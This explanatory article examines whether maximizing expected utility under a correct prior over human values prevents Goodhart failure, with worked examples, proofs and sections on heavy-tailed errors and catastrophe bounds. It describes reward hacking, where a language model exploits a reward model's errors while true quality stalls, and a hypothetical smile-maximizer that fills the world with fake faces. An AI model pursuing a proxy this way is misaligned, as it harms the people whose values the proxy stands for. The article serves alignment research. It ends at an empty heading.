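# Whether maximizing expected utility under a correct prior over values rules out Goodhart failure

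## What are Goodhart failure and a prior over values?

Goodhart failure is what goes wrong when someone optimizes a measurable stand-in for a goal instead of the goal itself. The name comes from an economist's 1975 remark about monetary policy. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, use it for the risk that a system that optimizes hard for a slightly wrong description of human values will bring about something people would hate. One proposed remedy is to give the system many candidate descriptions, each with a probability, and have it choose the action that does best on average across them. These probabilities are its prior over values. Researchers disagree about whether this works even when the probabilities are right, and about how much of the benefit remains when they are only nearly right.

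### Proxies and Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's Law*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers write, opens with a story about Soviet officials who graded a factory by how many shoes it produced. The number of shoes had been a good guide to productivity, but once the grade depended on it, the factory made more shoes, but tiny ones that nobody could use.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The true values, or true utility function, score each outcome by how good it really is by the standard the designers care about. In the story, that standard is roughly whether people have shoes they can wear. A proxy is something that can be measured or written down and that an agent optimizes in place of the true values, such as the shoe count in the story.

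In the early 1970s, central banks began to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, and each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown looked most extreme for the very measures the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern is apt to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The remark was a throwaway joke, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on auditing in British universities.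 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018) that Campbell's law, a similar statement about social indicators, arguably has priority.

Goodhart's explanation was that people affected by a target change their behaviour to meet it, and that the authorities who set it want to be able to claim success.

### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for a version of Goodhart failure that can occur even when nobody reacts to the target. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on the alignment reference site Arbital, derives it by combining Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, a result from decision analysis.

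James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because an option is more likely to rank first if its value was overestimated. Their illustration, reprinted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect a shortfall of 0.85. The shortfall grows with the number of options. With thirty, it is about two standard deviations, according to Luke Muehlhauser (2011) in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

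Uneven errors do more damage, because choosing the highest estimate favours the actions whose values the agent estimates least accurately. In an example on Arbital, five actions are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. Five others lose $20 each, and the estimates of them have a standard deviation of $100. An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimate will pick a losing one about nine times in ten.

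Yudkowsky replaces the estimate with a proxy for human values. Even without malice, a system that searches for high proxy scores will find both outcomes that are good and outcomes whose value the proxy overstates. A more powerful system searches through more possibilities, so it finds smaller mistakes in the proxy. The same problem arises if the system improves a plan in small steps instead of comparing options one at a time. If each step moves in the direction that raises the estimated score, the score will rise through the proxy's errors as well as through real gains.

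### Three results that share a name

People use "Goodhart failure" for at least three different results, and a correct distribution over values may prevent one of them without preventing another.

Predictable disappointment is the amount by which we should expect the chosen action's true value to fall below its estimate, on average, because the agent chose the action for its high estimate. The agent may still have made the best choice. In Smith and Winkler's illustration, all three options are worth zero, so no other choice would have been better and the only harm is a false hope. Arbital records a less trivial example from Garrabrant. If the true value and an observable score follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, the top-scoring option will usually be less good than its score suggests, but taking it is still the best way to get a high true value.

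An agent that optimizes a proxy can leave nobody worse off than before and still do worse than it could have. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) imagined 1,005 quantities that all start at zero and can only rise. An agent has a budget of 1,000, and investing an amount x in a quantity raises it to √x. The agent knows five quantities that people care about. It also knows that they care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which. If its proxy is the average of the five known quantities, the agent puts 200 into each, which raises them to about 14 and leaves everything else at zero. If an outcome is actually only as good as the lowest of the 105 quantities people care about, this plan scores zero, the same as doing nothing, while an even spread over all 1,005 quantities would have scored about 1.

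What counts as "possible" depends on whether we judge a choice ex ante, by its expectation before the outcome is known, or ex post, by the outcome itself. Ex ante, the even spread is the best plan for an agent that doesn't know which 105 quantities matter. Ex post, it falls well short of the roughly 3 that an agent could have scored if it had known.

The last result is an outcome worse than the status quo, so it would have been better to do nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat a story, with some doubt about its truth, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and there were more cobras afterwards than before. A catastrophe here means an outcome far worse than the status quo under the true values, and it is the result that alignment researchers fear most.

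Garrabrant also sorted Goodhart effects by their cause, and the four varieties have become standard:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the true value plus noise, so that selecting for high scores also selects for noise.
- Extremal: optimization pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between proxy and true value no longer holds.
- Causal: the optimizer's own intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher alters the grades instead of teaching.
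- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the proxy, as the cobra breeders did.

### Probabilities over values

Suppose the official in charge of the shoe factory drops the quota and admits to not knowing what customers want. They want either as many pairs as they can get or pairs that fit and last. Each possibility is a value hypothesis, a candidate for the true utility function. The value prior is the set of probabilities the official assigns to the hypotheses before seeing any evidence. Let each probability be one half.

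Then a customer, offered three flimsy pairs or one sturdy pair for the same money, takes the sturdy pair. To learn from this the official needs a likelihood, the assumed probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Say that a customer who wants quantity would choose this way with probability 0.2, and a customer who wants quality with probability 0.8. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

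P(u | evidence) = P(evidence | u) P(u) / Σ P(evidence | u′) P(u′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses u′. The products are 0.1 and 0.4, so the value posterior, the probabilities after the evidence, is 0.2 for quantity and 0.8 for quality. The likelihood is an assumption about how people's choices reflect what they value, and a different assumption would have given a different posterior from the same sale.

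Expected utility is the average of the utilities an action might have, each weighted by its probability. When the uncertainty is about values, the average runs over the value hypotheses, and the result is the action's mean utility:

Û(a) = Σ P(u | evidence) u(a)

Here u(a) is the utility of action a if hypothesis u is true. Often the agent is also unsure what the action will lead to. In that case u(a) is itself an average over outcomes, with weights from the agent's world model, meaning its beliefs about which outcomes its actions lead to, as distinct from how good those outcomes are. For the factory, with invented utilities:

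| Action | Utility if customers want quantity | Utility if customers want quality | Mean utility before the sale | Mean utility after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many tiny shoes | 10 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| A mixture | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Fewer, sturdy shoes | 2 | 10 | 6 | 8.4 |

Before the sale the mixture comes out ahead, as a hedge. Afterwards the sturdy shoes do.

The formula assumes that all the hypotheses measure utility on a common scale. If we multiply every number in the "quantity" column by ten, that hypothesis still ranks the three actions in the same order and proportions, and nothing about the customers has changed. But after the sale the tiny shoes now have a mean utility of 20, the mixture 19.6 and the sturdy shoes 12, so the official goes back to making tiny shoes. Somebody has to decide how much one point under one hypothesis is worth in points under another, and the customers'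 choices do not obviously settle it. Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* raises a related difficulty, that utility functions run into trouble wherever there are several independent objectives that can't be reduced to one another.

Daniel Dewey proposed such an agent in 2011, according to LessWrong's *Value Learning*, as an alternative to training an agent on a single reward signal. Dewey's agent would consider a pool of possible utility functions, assign each a probability based on its history of interaction with the world, and calculate an expected value over the whole pool. In current practice, the closest thing to a value hypothesis is a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score an AI system's outputs. Optimizing outputs against one reward model raises their true quality at first and can then lower it. Engineers call this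 decline overoptimization, and one way they have tried to delay it is by averaging several reward models.

### The argument and the two replies

Armstrong argued that ordinary expected utility maximization can handle Goodhart's problem if the agent properly accounts for everything it knows and everything it is unsure of. On this view, the agent that spent its budget on five quantities went wrong because its designers knew that people cared about a hundred more but left that knowledge out of the utility function.

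In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski granted that maximizing expected utility is the best strategy if the true utility function is drawn from the agent's distribution, but observed that averaging gives only a weak incentive to hedge. A plan can be terrible under one hypothesis and still have the highest expected utility because it does moderately better under many others, and if that one hypothesis is true, the result is a disaster.

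The other reply concerns misspecification, where a prior, likelihood or set of hypotheses does not match what it should describe. Demski argued that a weighted average of utility functions that are not quite right is also a utility function that is not quite right. Yudkowsky warned on Arbital that a wide enough search will find any flaw in the agent's uncertainty, just as it would find a flaw in a fixed proxy.

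The dispute also involves realizability and calibration. Realizability is the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers, however low its probability. This is a weaker assumption than a correct prior, but still a strong one for human values. An agent is calibrated if its stated estimates match what happens on average when it gives them. An observer can check this against a track record without knowing the truth in advance. Demski points out that Bayesian updating does not guarantee calibration. An agent may follow Bayes' rule exactly, repeatedly see that its estimates were too high, and still keep overestimating.

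## Why is maximizing mean utility optimal when the prior is right?

Suppose the official at the shoe factory has the right probabilities. Across many such factories, customers want quantity in half of them and quality in the other half, and they choose between flimsy and sturdy pairs at the rates the official assumes. An official who picks the action with the highest mean utility will then do at least as well, on average, as one who applies any other rule to the same evidence. The mean utility calculated for the chosen action will also match its actual utility on average, so the official won't be predictably disappointed. Both results have short proofs.

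### The two proofs

Write e for the evidence and Û(a, e) for the mean utility of action a once the agent has seen e. A decision rule d assigns an action d(e) to every e that the agent might see. The rule a* assigns to each e the action with the highest mean utility. To compare a* with any other rule d:

1. Fix the evidence e. The rule d now picks one particular action, d(e). Its expected true utility given e is Û(d(e), e), because that is what mean utility is when the posterior is right.
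2. No action has a higher mean utility given e than a*(e), so Û(a*(e), e) ≥ Û(d(e), e).
3. The inequality holds for every e, so it still holds after we average over e, weighting each by its probability:

E[u(a*)] = Σ P(e) Û(a*(e), e) ≥ Σ P(e) Û(d(e), e) = E[u(d)]

Choosing at random doesn't help either. If you toss a coin to choose between two actions, your expected utility is the average of their mean utilities, which can't be more than the larger of the two.

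The second proof uses the law of iterated expectations: to find an overall average, we can sort the cases into groups, average within each group, and then average the results, weighting each group by its size. Here we group the cases by their evidence. Within the group for e, the agent always takes the same action, a*(e), and always expects Û(a*(e), e) from it. The average true utility in the group is also Û(a*(e), e). So the gap between true utility and estimate averages zero in every group, and therefore overall:

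E[u(a*) − Û(a*, e)] = Σ P(e) [Û(a*(e), e) − Û(a*(e), e)] = 0

This argument doesn't depend on the number of actions, so the gap is zero whether the agent searched three options or a billion. It also applies to any rule that depends only on the evidence, including one that picks the worst action.

The factory has few enough cases to check by hand. If the customer buys one sturdy pair, the official makes sturdy shoes, with a mean utility of 8.4. If the customer takes the three flimsy pairs instead, the posterior is 0.8 for quantity, and tiny shoes have the highest mean utility, at 8.

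| What customers want | What the customer bought | Probability | Official makes | Mean utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Sturdy pair | 0.4 | Sturdy shoes | 8.4 | 10 |
| Quantity | Sturdy pair | 0.1 | Sturdy shoes | 8.4 | 2 |
| Quantity | Flimsy pairs | 0.4 | Tiny shoes | 8 | 10 |
| Quality | Flimsy pairs | 0.1 | Tiny shoes | 8 | 0 |

Weighted by probability, the last two columns both average 8.2. An official who always made the mixture would get 7. One who made sturdy shoes after a sturdy sale and the mixture otherwise would get 7.7.

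These averages cover all four rows. In factories where customers want quality, the official expects 8.32 on average but gets 8. Always making sturdy shoes there would have yielded 10. In factories where customers want quantity, the official expects 8.08 on average and gets 8.4. The shortfall in the first kind of factory cancels the excess in the second only because the two kinds are as common as the prior implies.

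A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, derived the second result for an agent whose evidence is a proxy score for each action. Their *AISC team report* (2023) concludes that in this sense "Bayes beats Goodhart", though the chosen action may still turn out badly. Demski had earlier made the same claim about regressional Goodhart, but withdrew it in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*

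### The conditions

The proofs assume a correct prior, a correct likelihood, exact computation and finite expectations. If the agent is also unsure what its actions will lead to, its world model must also be correct.

A prior is right if the true values turn up as often as its probabilities imply. The statistician Andrew Gelman's *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) gives the general rule that Bayesian estimates are calibrated when averaged over the prior used in the analysis, and in general are not if the real distribution is different. It is much less clear what being right could mean for a prior over human values, which exist only once.

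A wrong likelihood can do as much harm as a wrong prior. Suppose customers take the sturdy pair half the time regardless of what they want, perhaps because they choose by colour. The sale then carries no information, but the official still reacts to it as before. Half the time the official makes sturdy shoes, which are really worth 6 on average, and half the time tiny ones, which are worth 5. The official expects 8.2 but gets 5.5, and would have got 7 by ignoring the sale and making the mixture, so both results fail even though the prior is correct.

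Exact computation requires the agent to calculate every mean utility correctly and to search all the actions. If it fails only at the search, it may miss the best action and lose some utility, but its estimate for the action it does take is still right on average. If it miscalculates the mean utilities, it will tend to choose actions whose mean utilities it has overstated, so it will again tend to get less utility than it expected.

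Finally, the expectations must be finite. Suppose an action is worth 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the mean utility, so the total is infinite. An agent can't rank two such actions by their means, and the gap in the second proof becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. This problem can't arise if the utilities have an upper and a lower limit.

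None of this requires the errors to follow a normal distribution, or to be independent of each other or of the true values.

### Why unbiased estimates still disappoint

The optimizer's curse does not contradict the second proof, because the estimates in the two cases are correct on average in different senses. Smith and Winkler's decision maker also picks the option with the highest estimate, but is predictably disappointed.

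Smith and Winkler assumed that the estimates are unbiased given the truth. If we hold the true values fixed and repeat the whole study many times, the estimates of each option will average out to its true value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that this isn't enough. Let V be an estimate and μ a true value, and suppose option i has the highest estimate while option j is truly the best. Then

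Vᵢ − μᵢ ≥ Vᵢ − μⱼ ≥ Vⱼ − μⱼ

The first step holds because μⱼ ≥ μᵢ, and the second because Vᵢ ≥ Vⱼ. The last term averages zero because option j is best in every repetition and its estimate is unbiased. So the first term, the disappointment, averages zero or more.

In Smith and Winkler's illustration with three worthless options, the disappointment of 0.85 is the average of the largest of the three errors. With ten options it is 1.54. Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, because their estimates then differ only by their errors. If the true values are spread out, the best option often ranks first because of its true value, and its estimate is unbiased.

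Smith and Winkler simulated this effect with three options whose true values were a fixed distance apart, but a mistake in the simulation made the disappointment shrink much too fast as that distance grew. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures after a consultant, Tim Nieman, spotted the error. When the options are one standard deviation of noise apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time and should expect a disappointment of 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first published. At three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

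Correlated errors also weaken the curse. Take two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate will be too high three times in four, so the chosen estimate is too high by 0.5 on average. If both errors always go the same way, the chosen estimate is too low as often as it is too high, so there is no expected disappointment. This partly protects a comparison of R&D strategies that all rely on the same guess about technical success.

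A posterior mean is unbiased given the evidence instead. If we collect all the cases in which the agent would see exactly these estimates, the true value of each option, averaged over those cases, equals its posterior mean. In symbols, the two properties are

E[Vᵢ | μ] = μᵢ (unbiased given the truth)

E[μᵢ | V] = Ûᵢ (unbiased given the evidence)

The agent's choice depends only on the estimates V. If a study is repeated with the true values held fixed, option i wins in some repetitions and loses in others, and it tends to win when its error is large and positive. Its estimate is therefore too high on average in the repetitions it wins, even if it is right on average across all of them. If the evidence is held fixed instead, the estimates are fixed too, so option i wins in every case or loses in every case. Picking the winner then doesn't select cases with unusual errors, and the average error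 stays the same. Smith and Winkler made the same diagnosis in a passage that a reader quotes under *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. They say that when we decide, we know the estimates and not the true values, so we should use averages conditional on the estimates.

Their remedy is for the decision maker to put a prior on the true values, describe how accurate the estimates are, apply Bayes' rule, and rank the options by posterior mean. Ben-Haim objects on practical grounds, asking where we get these distributions.

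### Thirty options with equal noise

In *How much do you believe your results?* (2023), Eric Neyman imagines a large number of interventions whose true qualities follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. A randomized trial measures the quality of each, with added noise that follows the same distribution.

A trial's result is then the sum of the quality and the noise, which are independent and have the same distribution. By symmetry, each accounts for half of the result on average. An intervention that scored 3 therefore has a posterior mean quality of 1.5.

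With 30 interventions, the highest raw result averages about 2.9. The true quality of that intervention averages only about 1.4, as the posterior mean predicts. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of interventions, including Neyman's two thousand.

| Interventions | Top raw result, on average | Its true quality, on average | Its posterior mean, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
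| 30 | 2.89 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 2,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 2.43 |

As the search widens, someone who believes the raw results will be more and more disappointed in absolute terms, but halving the results prevents this. The wider search is worthwhile either way, because the chosen intervention gets better.

Pulling an estimate towards the average of the prior in this way is known as shrinkage. If the true values have mean m and standard deviation τ, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the posterior mean is

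Û = m + w(V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here both standard deviations are one, so w is one half. Every result shrinks by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change, and the decision maker picks the same intervention with or without Bayes' rule. The curse then only makes the decision maker expect too much from that intervention, as Andrew Gelman (2026) also points out in a blog post titled *The optimizer's curse*.

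Even with the right posterior, the agent doesn't know the interventions' true qualities. The best of the 30 has a true quality of about 2.04 on average, and picking the one with the top result yields about 0.6 less than that. In one run out of 31, the intervention with the top result is worse than the average intervention.

### Unequal noise

When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can change the decision. Suppose the true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 20. One option has an estimate of 10 with a noise standard deviation of 2, and another has an estimate of 100 with a noise standard deviation of 100.

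For the first option, w = 400/404, or about 0.99, and the posterior mean is 9.9. For the second, w = 400/10,400, or about 0.04, and the posterior mean is 3.8. So the agent should take the first option, even though its estimate is only 10. The noisy estimate would have to exceed 257 for the second option to be better.

The estimate of 100 provides hardly any information, reducing the standard deviation of the agent's uncertainty about the second option only from 20 to 19.6. An agent that ranks options by raw estimates would still take this option and lose about 6 in expected utility. It would not only expect too much but also choose worse than it could have, because a better option was available and the agent had the evidence to identify it. The same thing happens in Arbital's example of ten actions, where the action with the highest estimate usually loses money.

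### When the highest score is not the best

In both examples, the agent knew how noisy each estimate was. Often an agent will know only that some scores are much less reliable than others. The AI Safety Camp team built several toy models of this kind. In each, the agent sees a proxy score for every action and knows the exact distributions of the true values and the errors, so its beliefs are ideal. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate the expected true value for each possible score.

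In one model, the errors are normally distributed, but each action has its own noise level, which the agent doesn't observe. The true values are either uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5 or standard normal. In both versions, the best action has a fairly modest score, because the expected true value rises with the score up to that point and then falls back towards zero, the average true value of all the actions.

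A simpler version, with invented numbers, has only two noise levels. The true values follow a standard normal distribution. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for nine actions in ten and 10 for the rest. The agent can't see an action's noise level, but the score is a clue to it, because a low-noise action will seldom score as high as 4.

| Proxy score | Probability that the score is reliable | Expected true value |
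|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 93% | 1.84 |
| 3 | 52% | 1.57 |
| 4 | 3% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.04% | 0.05 |

Given a choice of one action at each of these scores, an agent with the right prior takes the one that scored 2, while an agent that maximizes the proxy takes the one that scored 5 and gets almost nothing from its search.

Expected true value can also rise and fall more than once as the proxy score increases. In the model that the team nicknamed "Goodhart's rollercoaster", most errors lie close to −1, 0 or 1. If the true values are between −0.5 and 0.5, a score of 0.4 most likely means a true value near 0.4 and almost no error, while a score of 0.6 most likely means a true value near −0.4 and an error near 1. This small increase in the score comes with a large drop in expected true value, even though both scores are in the middle of the range.

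These models support the argument that the right prior is enough to deal with proxy errors, in the sense that the agent does as well as its evidence allows. But it avoids the bad scores only because it knows the exact distribution of the errors. When the team replaced the ideal beliefs with estimated ones, Goodhart effects reappeared.

### Heavy-tailed errors

How much an agent can gain from very high scores depends on how often large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Lognormal and power-law distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

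Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, studied an optimizer that accepts only options whose proxy score is above some threshold, and asked what happens to their average true value as the threshold rises. The score is the true value plus an independent error. They proved two results:

- Suppose the error is heavy-tailed, in a slightly stronger sense than the definition above, and the tail of the true values is lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor. Then the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options. Extreme selection on the proxy achieves nothing.
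- Suppose the tail of the error falls faster than any exponential, and the true values have no upper limit. Then the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit.

The score is the sum of the true value and an error. If both are normally distributed, a very high score usually means that both are high, because two fairly large components are far more probable than one enormous one. With heavy tails, one enormous component is the more likely explanation, and if the error has the heavier tail, that component will nearly always be the error. Selecting for high scores can still help at moderate thresholds. In one of their examples, the average true value first rises with the threshold and then declines.

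The AI Safety Camp team found the same pattern when they varied the tails of both distributions. The expected true value stopped growing with the score only when the error's tail was at least as heavy as an exponential tail and heavier than the tail of the true values.

Thomas and Kwa named the failure "catastrophic Goodhart", after the machine-learning term "catastrophic forgetting". A reader objected that being no better off than without optimizing isn't a catastrophe. As long as errors and true values are independent, selecting for a high score can't lower the expected true value below the average of all options. The reply was that the average may be terrible, since a very powerful system that put the world into a random state would cause a global disaster.

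An agent that maximizes mean utility under the right prior avoids this failure too. It knows that an extreme score is almost certainly an error, so its posterior mean for that option returns to the prior mean, and it prefers an option with a lower score. Statisticians call this behaviour "rejection of outliers". *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) cites a review by Anthony O'Hagan and Luis Pericchi, who found that it occurs, broadly, when the noise has fatter tails than the signal. Heavy-tailed errors reduce what the agent can learn from high scores, but they do not affect either proof.

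Language model training is closer to the threshold-raising optimizer. Developers commonly train a model to score highly on a reward model, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far its behaviour has moved. They hope that a model that stays close to the original won't find the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the model produces outputs with a reward above a huge number t with probability 100/t, and otherwise behaves as before. These outputs alone add at least 100 to its average reward. As t grows, they become so rare that the penalty shrinks towards zero. The model can therefore get as much reward as we like with almost no penalty, while its true utility stays about where it started.

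They then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately normal, and so did the smaller reward model's scores for random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are also light-tailed.

If those errors were also independent of true quality, optimizing harder should keep improving the outputs, but earlier experiments had found that true quality eventually declines. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality. They give a simple example in which this dependence spoils the favourable result. True values follow a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is perfectly accurate except for true values between −1 and 1, where it has normally distributed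 noise with a variance of 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value, but a very high score nearly always comes from a mediocre option with a large error, because truly excellent options are much rarer.

Stronger kinds of dependence can make optimization harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it lowers the expected true value. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post argued that we should expect this sort of dependence. Smiles on human-looking faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world where most such faces belong to inanimate copies, and an optimizer that maximizes smiles has a reason to create that world. Neither proof assumes independence, so an agent with the right prior and likelihood would allow for this dependence too. Its beliefs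 would have to include how the link between smiles and happiness changes in worlds nobody has seen.

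## Can the best action in expectation still be a catastrophe?

It can, even when nothing is misspecified. Suppose an agent has ten value hypotheses left, each with probability one tenth, and these probabilities are right. The status quo is worth 0 under all ten. The agent can choose between two actions:

| Action | Utility under nine hypotheses | Utility under the tenth | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
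| A | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The agent picks A, and one time in ten the result is −50, far below the status quo, even though its prior, likelihood, world model and arithmetic are all correct. The agent isn't predictably disappointed either. Nine times in ten it gets 6 more than the 4 it expected, and one time in ten it gets 54 less, so the gaps average zero.

A's value under the tenth hypothesis would have to be below −60 before the agent switched to B. If that hypothesis had a probability of one in a hundred instead, the agent would keep choosing A until that value fell below −690. In general, the agent will risk a larger loss when the loss is less likely. It will risk a loss L with probability p, for a gain G otherwise, whenever L is less than G(1 − p)/p.

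### What a high mean guarantees

If utilities have an upper and a lower limit, a high mean does restrict the chance of a very bad result. Rescale utilities to run from 0 to 1. Let m be the mean utility of an action and q the probability that its utility is ε or less. The utility is at most ε in those cases and at most 1 in the others, so

m ≤ qε + (1 − q), and therefore q ≤ (1 − m)/(1 − ε)

If the mean utility is 0.9, the chance that utility is 0.1 or less is at most 11%. To guarantee that this chance is below one in a million, the mean would have to be above 0.999999.

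On this scale −50 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, so action A has a mean of 0.9 and action B a mean of 0.883. The upper bound on A's chance of the worst result is 10%, which is its actual chance. B never leads to the worst result, but its bound is higher, at 11.7%, because the bound depends only on the mean and B's mean is lower.

The upper limit is essential because without one, an action that leads to −50 in 99 cases out of 100 can still have a mean of 4 if the remaining case is worth 5,350.

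A guarantee can distinguish A from B only if it treats each hypothesis separately. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves such a guarantee for an agent that is unsure which of many theories is true. The paper multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm that theory implies, then divides the largest of these products by δ times the true theory's prior probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the result. This holds because the true theory's posterior has at most a δ chance of ever dropping below δ times its prior.

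If −50 counts as harm and the bound is applied before any evidence comes in, the largest product for A is 0.1. Dividing by 0.1δ gives 1/δ, which is more than 1 and so offers no assurance. For B, every product is zero, so the bound is zero. However, the guarantee can be very strict. If the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, keeping the probability of harm below 1% requires every product to be below 0.00005.

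### How much weight a hypothesis needs

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski asked how probable the true hypothesis must be to guarantee that the agent gives it any consideration. On a first analysis, the answer is more than one half.

To see why, let every hypothesis run from 0 to 1 and let w be the probability of the true one. Some action scores 1 under the true hypothesis, so its mean is at least w. An action that scores 0 under the true hypothesis can have a mean as high as 1 − w, if it scores 1 under all the others. When w is below one half, 1 − w is the larger number and the agent may choose that action. When w is above one half, it can't. More exactly, if the chosen action has true utility u, its mean is at most wu + (1 − w), and this must be at least w. So

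u ≥ 2 − 1/w

A probability of 0.6 guarantees only a third of the best possible utility, and a probability of 0.9 guarantees 0.89.

Demski points out that a hypothesis's probability sets the rate at which the agent trades it off against other hypotheses, so a hypothesis with a probability of 30% may get less than 30% of the resources. A commenter had suggested that mixing two goals would favour outcomes that do well on both. Demski replied with an agent that puts 50% on a utility function that counts paperclips and 50% on one that counts staples. The agent might look for an object that serves as both, a "stapleclip", but if stapleclips are too bulky, it will gamble on one goal and ignore the other.

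Suppose there is enough metal for 100 paperclips or 100 staples, and each is equally likely to be the one with value. Making only paperclips has an expected utility of 50, and so does any split between the two. Stapleclips do better only if each takes less than twice the metal of a paperclip, because the agent must be able to make more than 50. If they take at least that much metal and the probability that paperclips have value rises to 51%, the agent puts all the metal into paperclips, with a 49% chance that the result is worthless.

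Armstrong defends this kind of gamble in *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019). A robot is rewarded for each turn it spends in one of two squares, and it thinks the left square is slightly more likely than the right to be the rewarded one, so it goes left and stays there. Suppose you knew that your values matched one of these two hypotheses, but not which one the robot would find more probable. You would approve of a rule that always follows the more probable hypothesis, because a robot that moves between the squares wastes turns in the middle. You would object only after learning that the robot had settled on the square you don't value. Whether approval in advance is enough depends on whether we should judge the agent by its expectations or by the outcome.

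### Symmetric errors

Averaging over hypotheses may not change the agent's behaviour at all. Armstrong, who generally defends averaging, worked out a simple case. Write the true utility of an action as its proxy score plus a gap:

u(a) = v(a) + g(a)

The agent knows the proxy v but not the gap g. Suppose its distribution over gaps is symmetric, so that any set of gaps is as probable as the same set with all the signs reversed. The gap then averages zero for every action, so each action's expected utility equals its proxy score. The agent therefore maximizes the proxy, as it would if it were certain that v was the true utility.

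For example, a cautious plan has a proxy score of 10 and a gap of either +1 or −1. An extreme plan has a score of 100 and a gap of either +500 or −500. The agent takes the extreme plan, and half the time its true utility is −400. If the distribution is correct, the extreme plan is still the best choice in expectation.

To behave differently, the agent would have to know that large gaps tend to be negative. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong argues that this is a substantive belief about human values. Any goal that declines when someone pushes its proxy too far has a mirror-image goal that rises faster and faster in the same circumstances. If the original goal is human flourishing and the proxy is GDP, the mirror-image goal is twice GDP minus human flourishing. An agent that considered the two goals equally likely would keep maximizing GDP. A commenter objected that the mirror-image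 goal is more complicated, which would be a reason to give it a lower prior probability.

Suppose we tell the agent that the plan with the highest proxy score has lower true utility than the cautious one. The extreme plan's score is 90 points higher, so the cautious plan's gap must be more than 90 points above the extreme plan's. That rules out a gap of +500 for the extreme plan, so its mean utility drops to −400 and the agent chooses the cautious plan. A more capable agent can reach higher proxy scores, so the same information rules out more of its hypotheses. But the information covers only the highest-scoring extreme plan. If another plan scores 99 and has its own symmetric gap, unrelated to the first, the agent will choose that plan instead.

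In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) build a model on a related fact, that the present world is much better than most worlds a powerful optimizer might create. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, so its owner keeps roughly what they had. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a reward chosen without any information about the world or its owner's wishes will rearrange everything to suit that reward. They set a threshold between the two robots' average results and count anything below it as catastrophic. They then give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with virtually any fixed objective about outcomes will fall below the threshold, unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about their preferences.

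This doesn't contradict the proof that maximizing mean utility is optimal. The model only works if the environment is evidence about values. If it weren't, a robot could maximize the prior average of the true reward without any information about its own world or owner and do at least as well as the untrained robot, so the threshold couldn't exist. An objective fixed before the agent sees its environment leaves this evidence out. An agent that used this evidence to update a correct prior over values would do no worse, on average, than the untrained robot.

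### The double-counting reply

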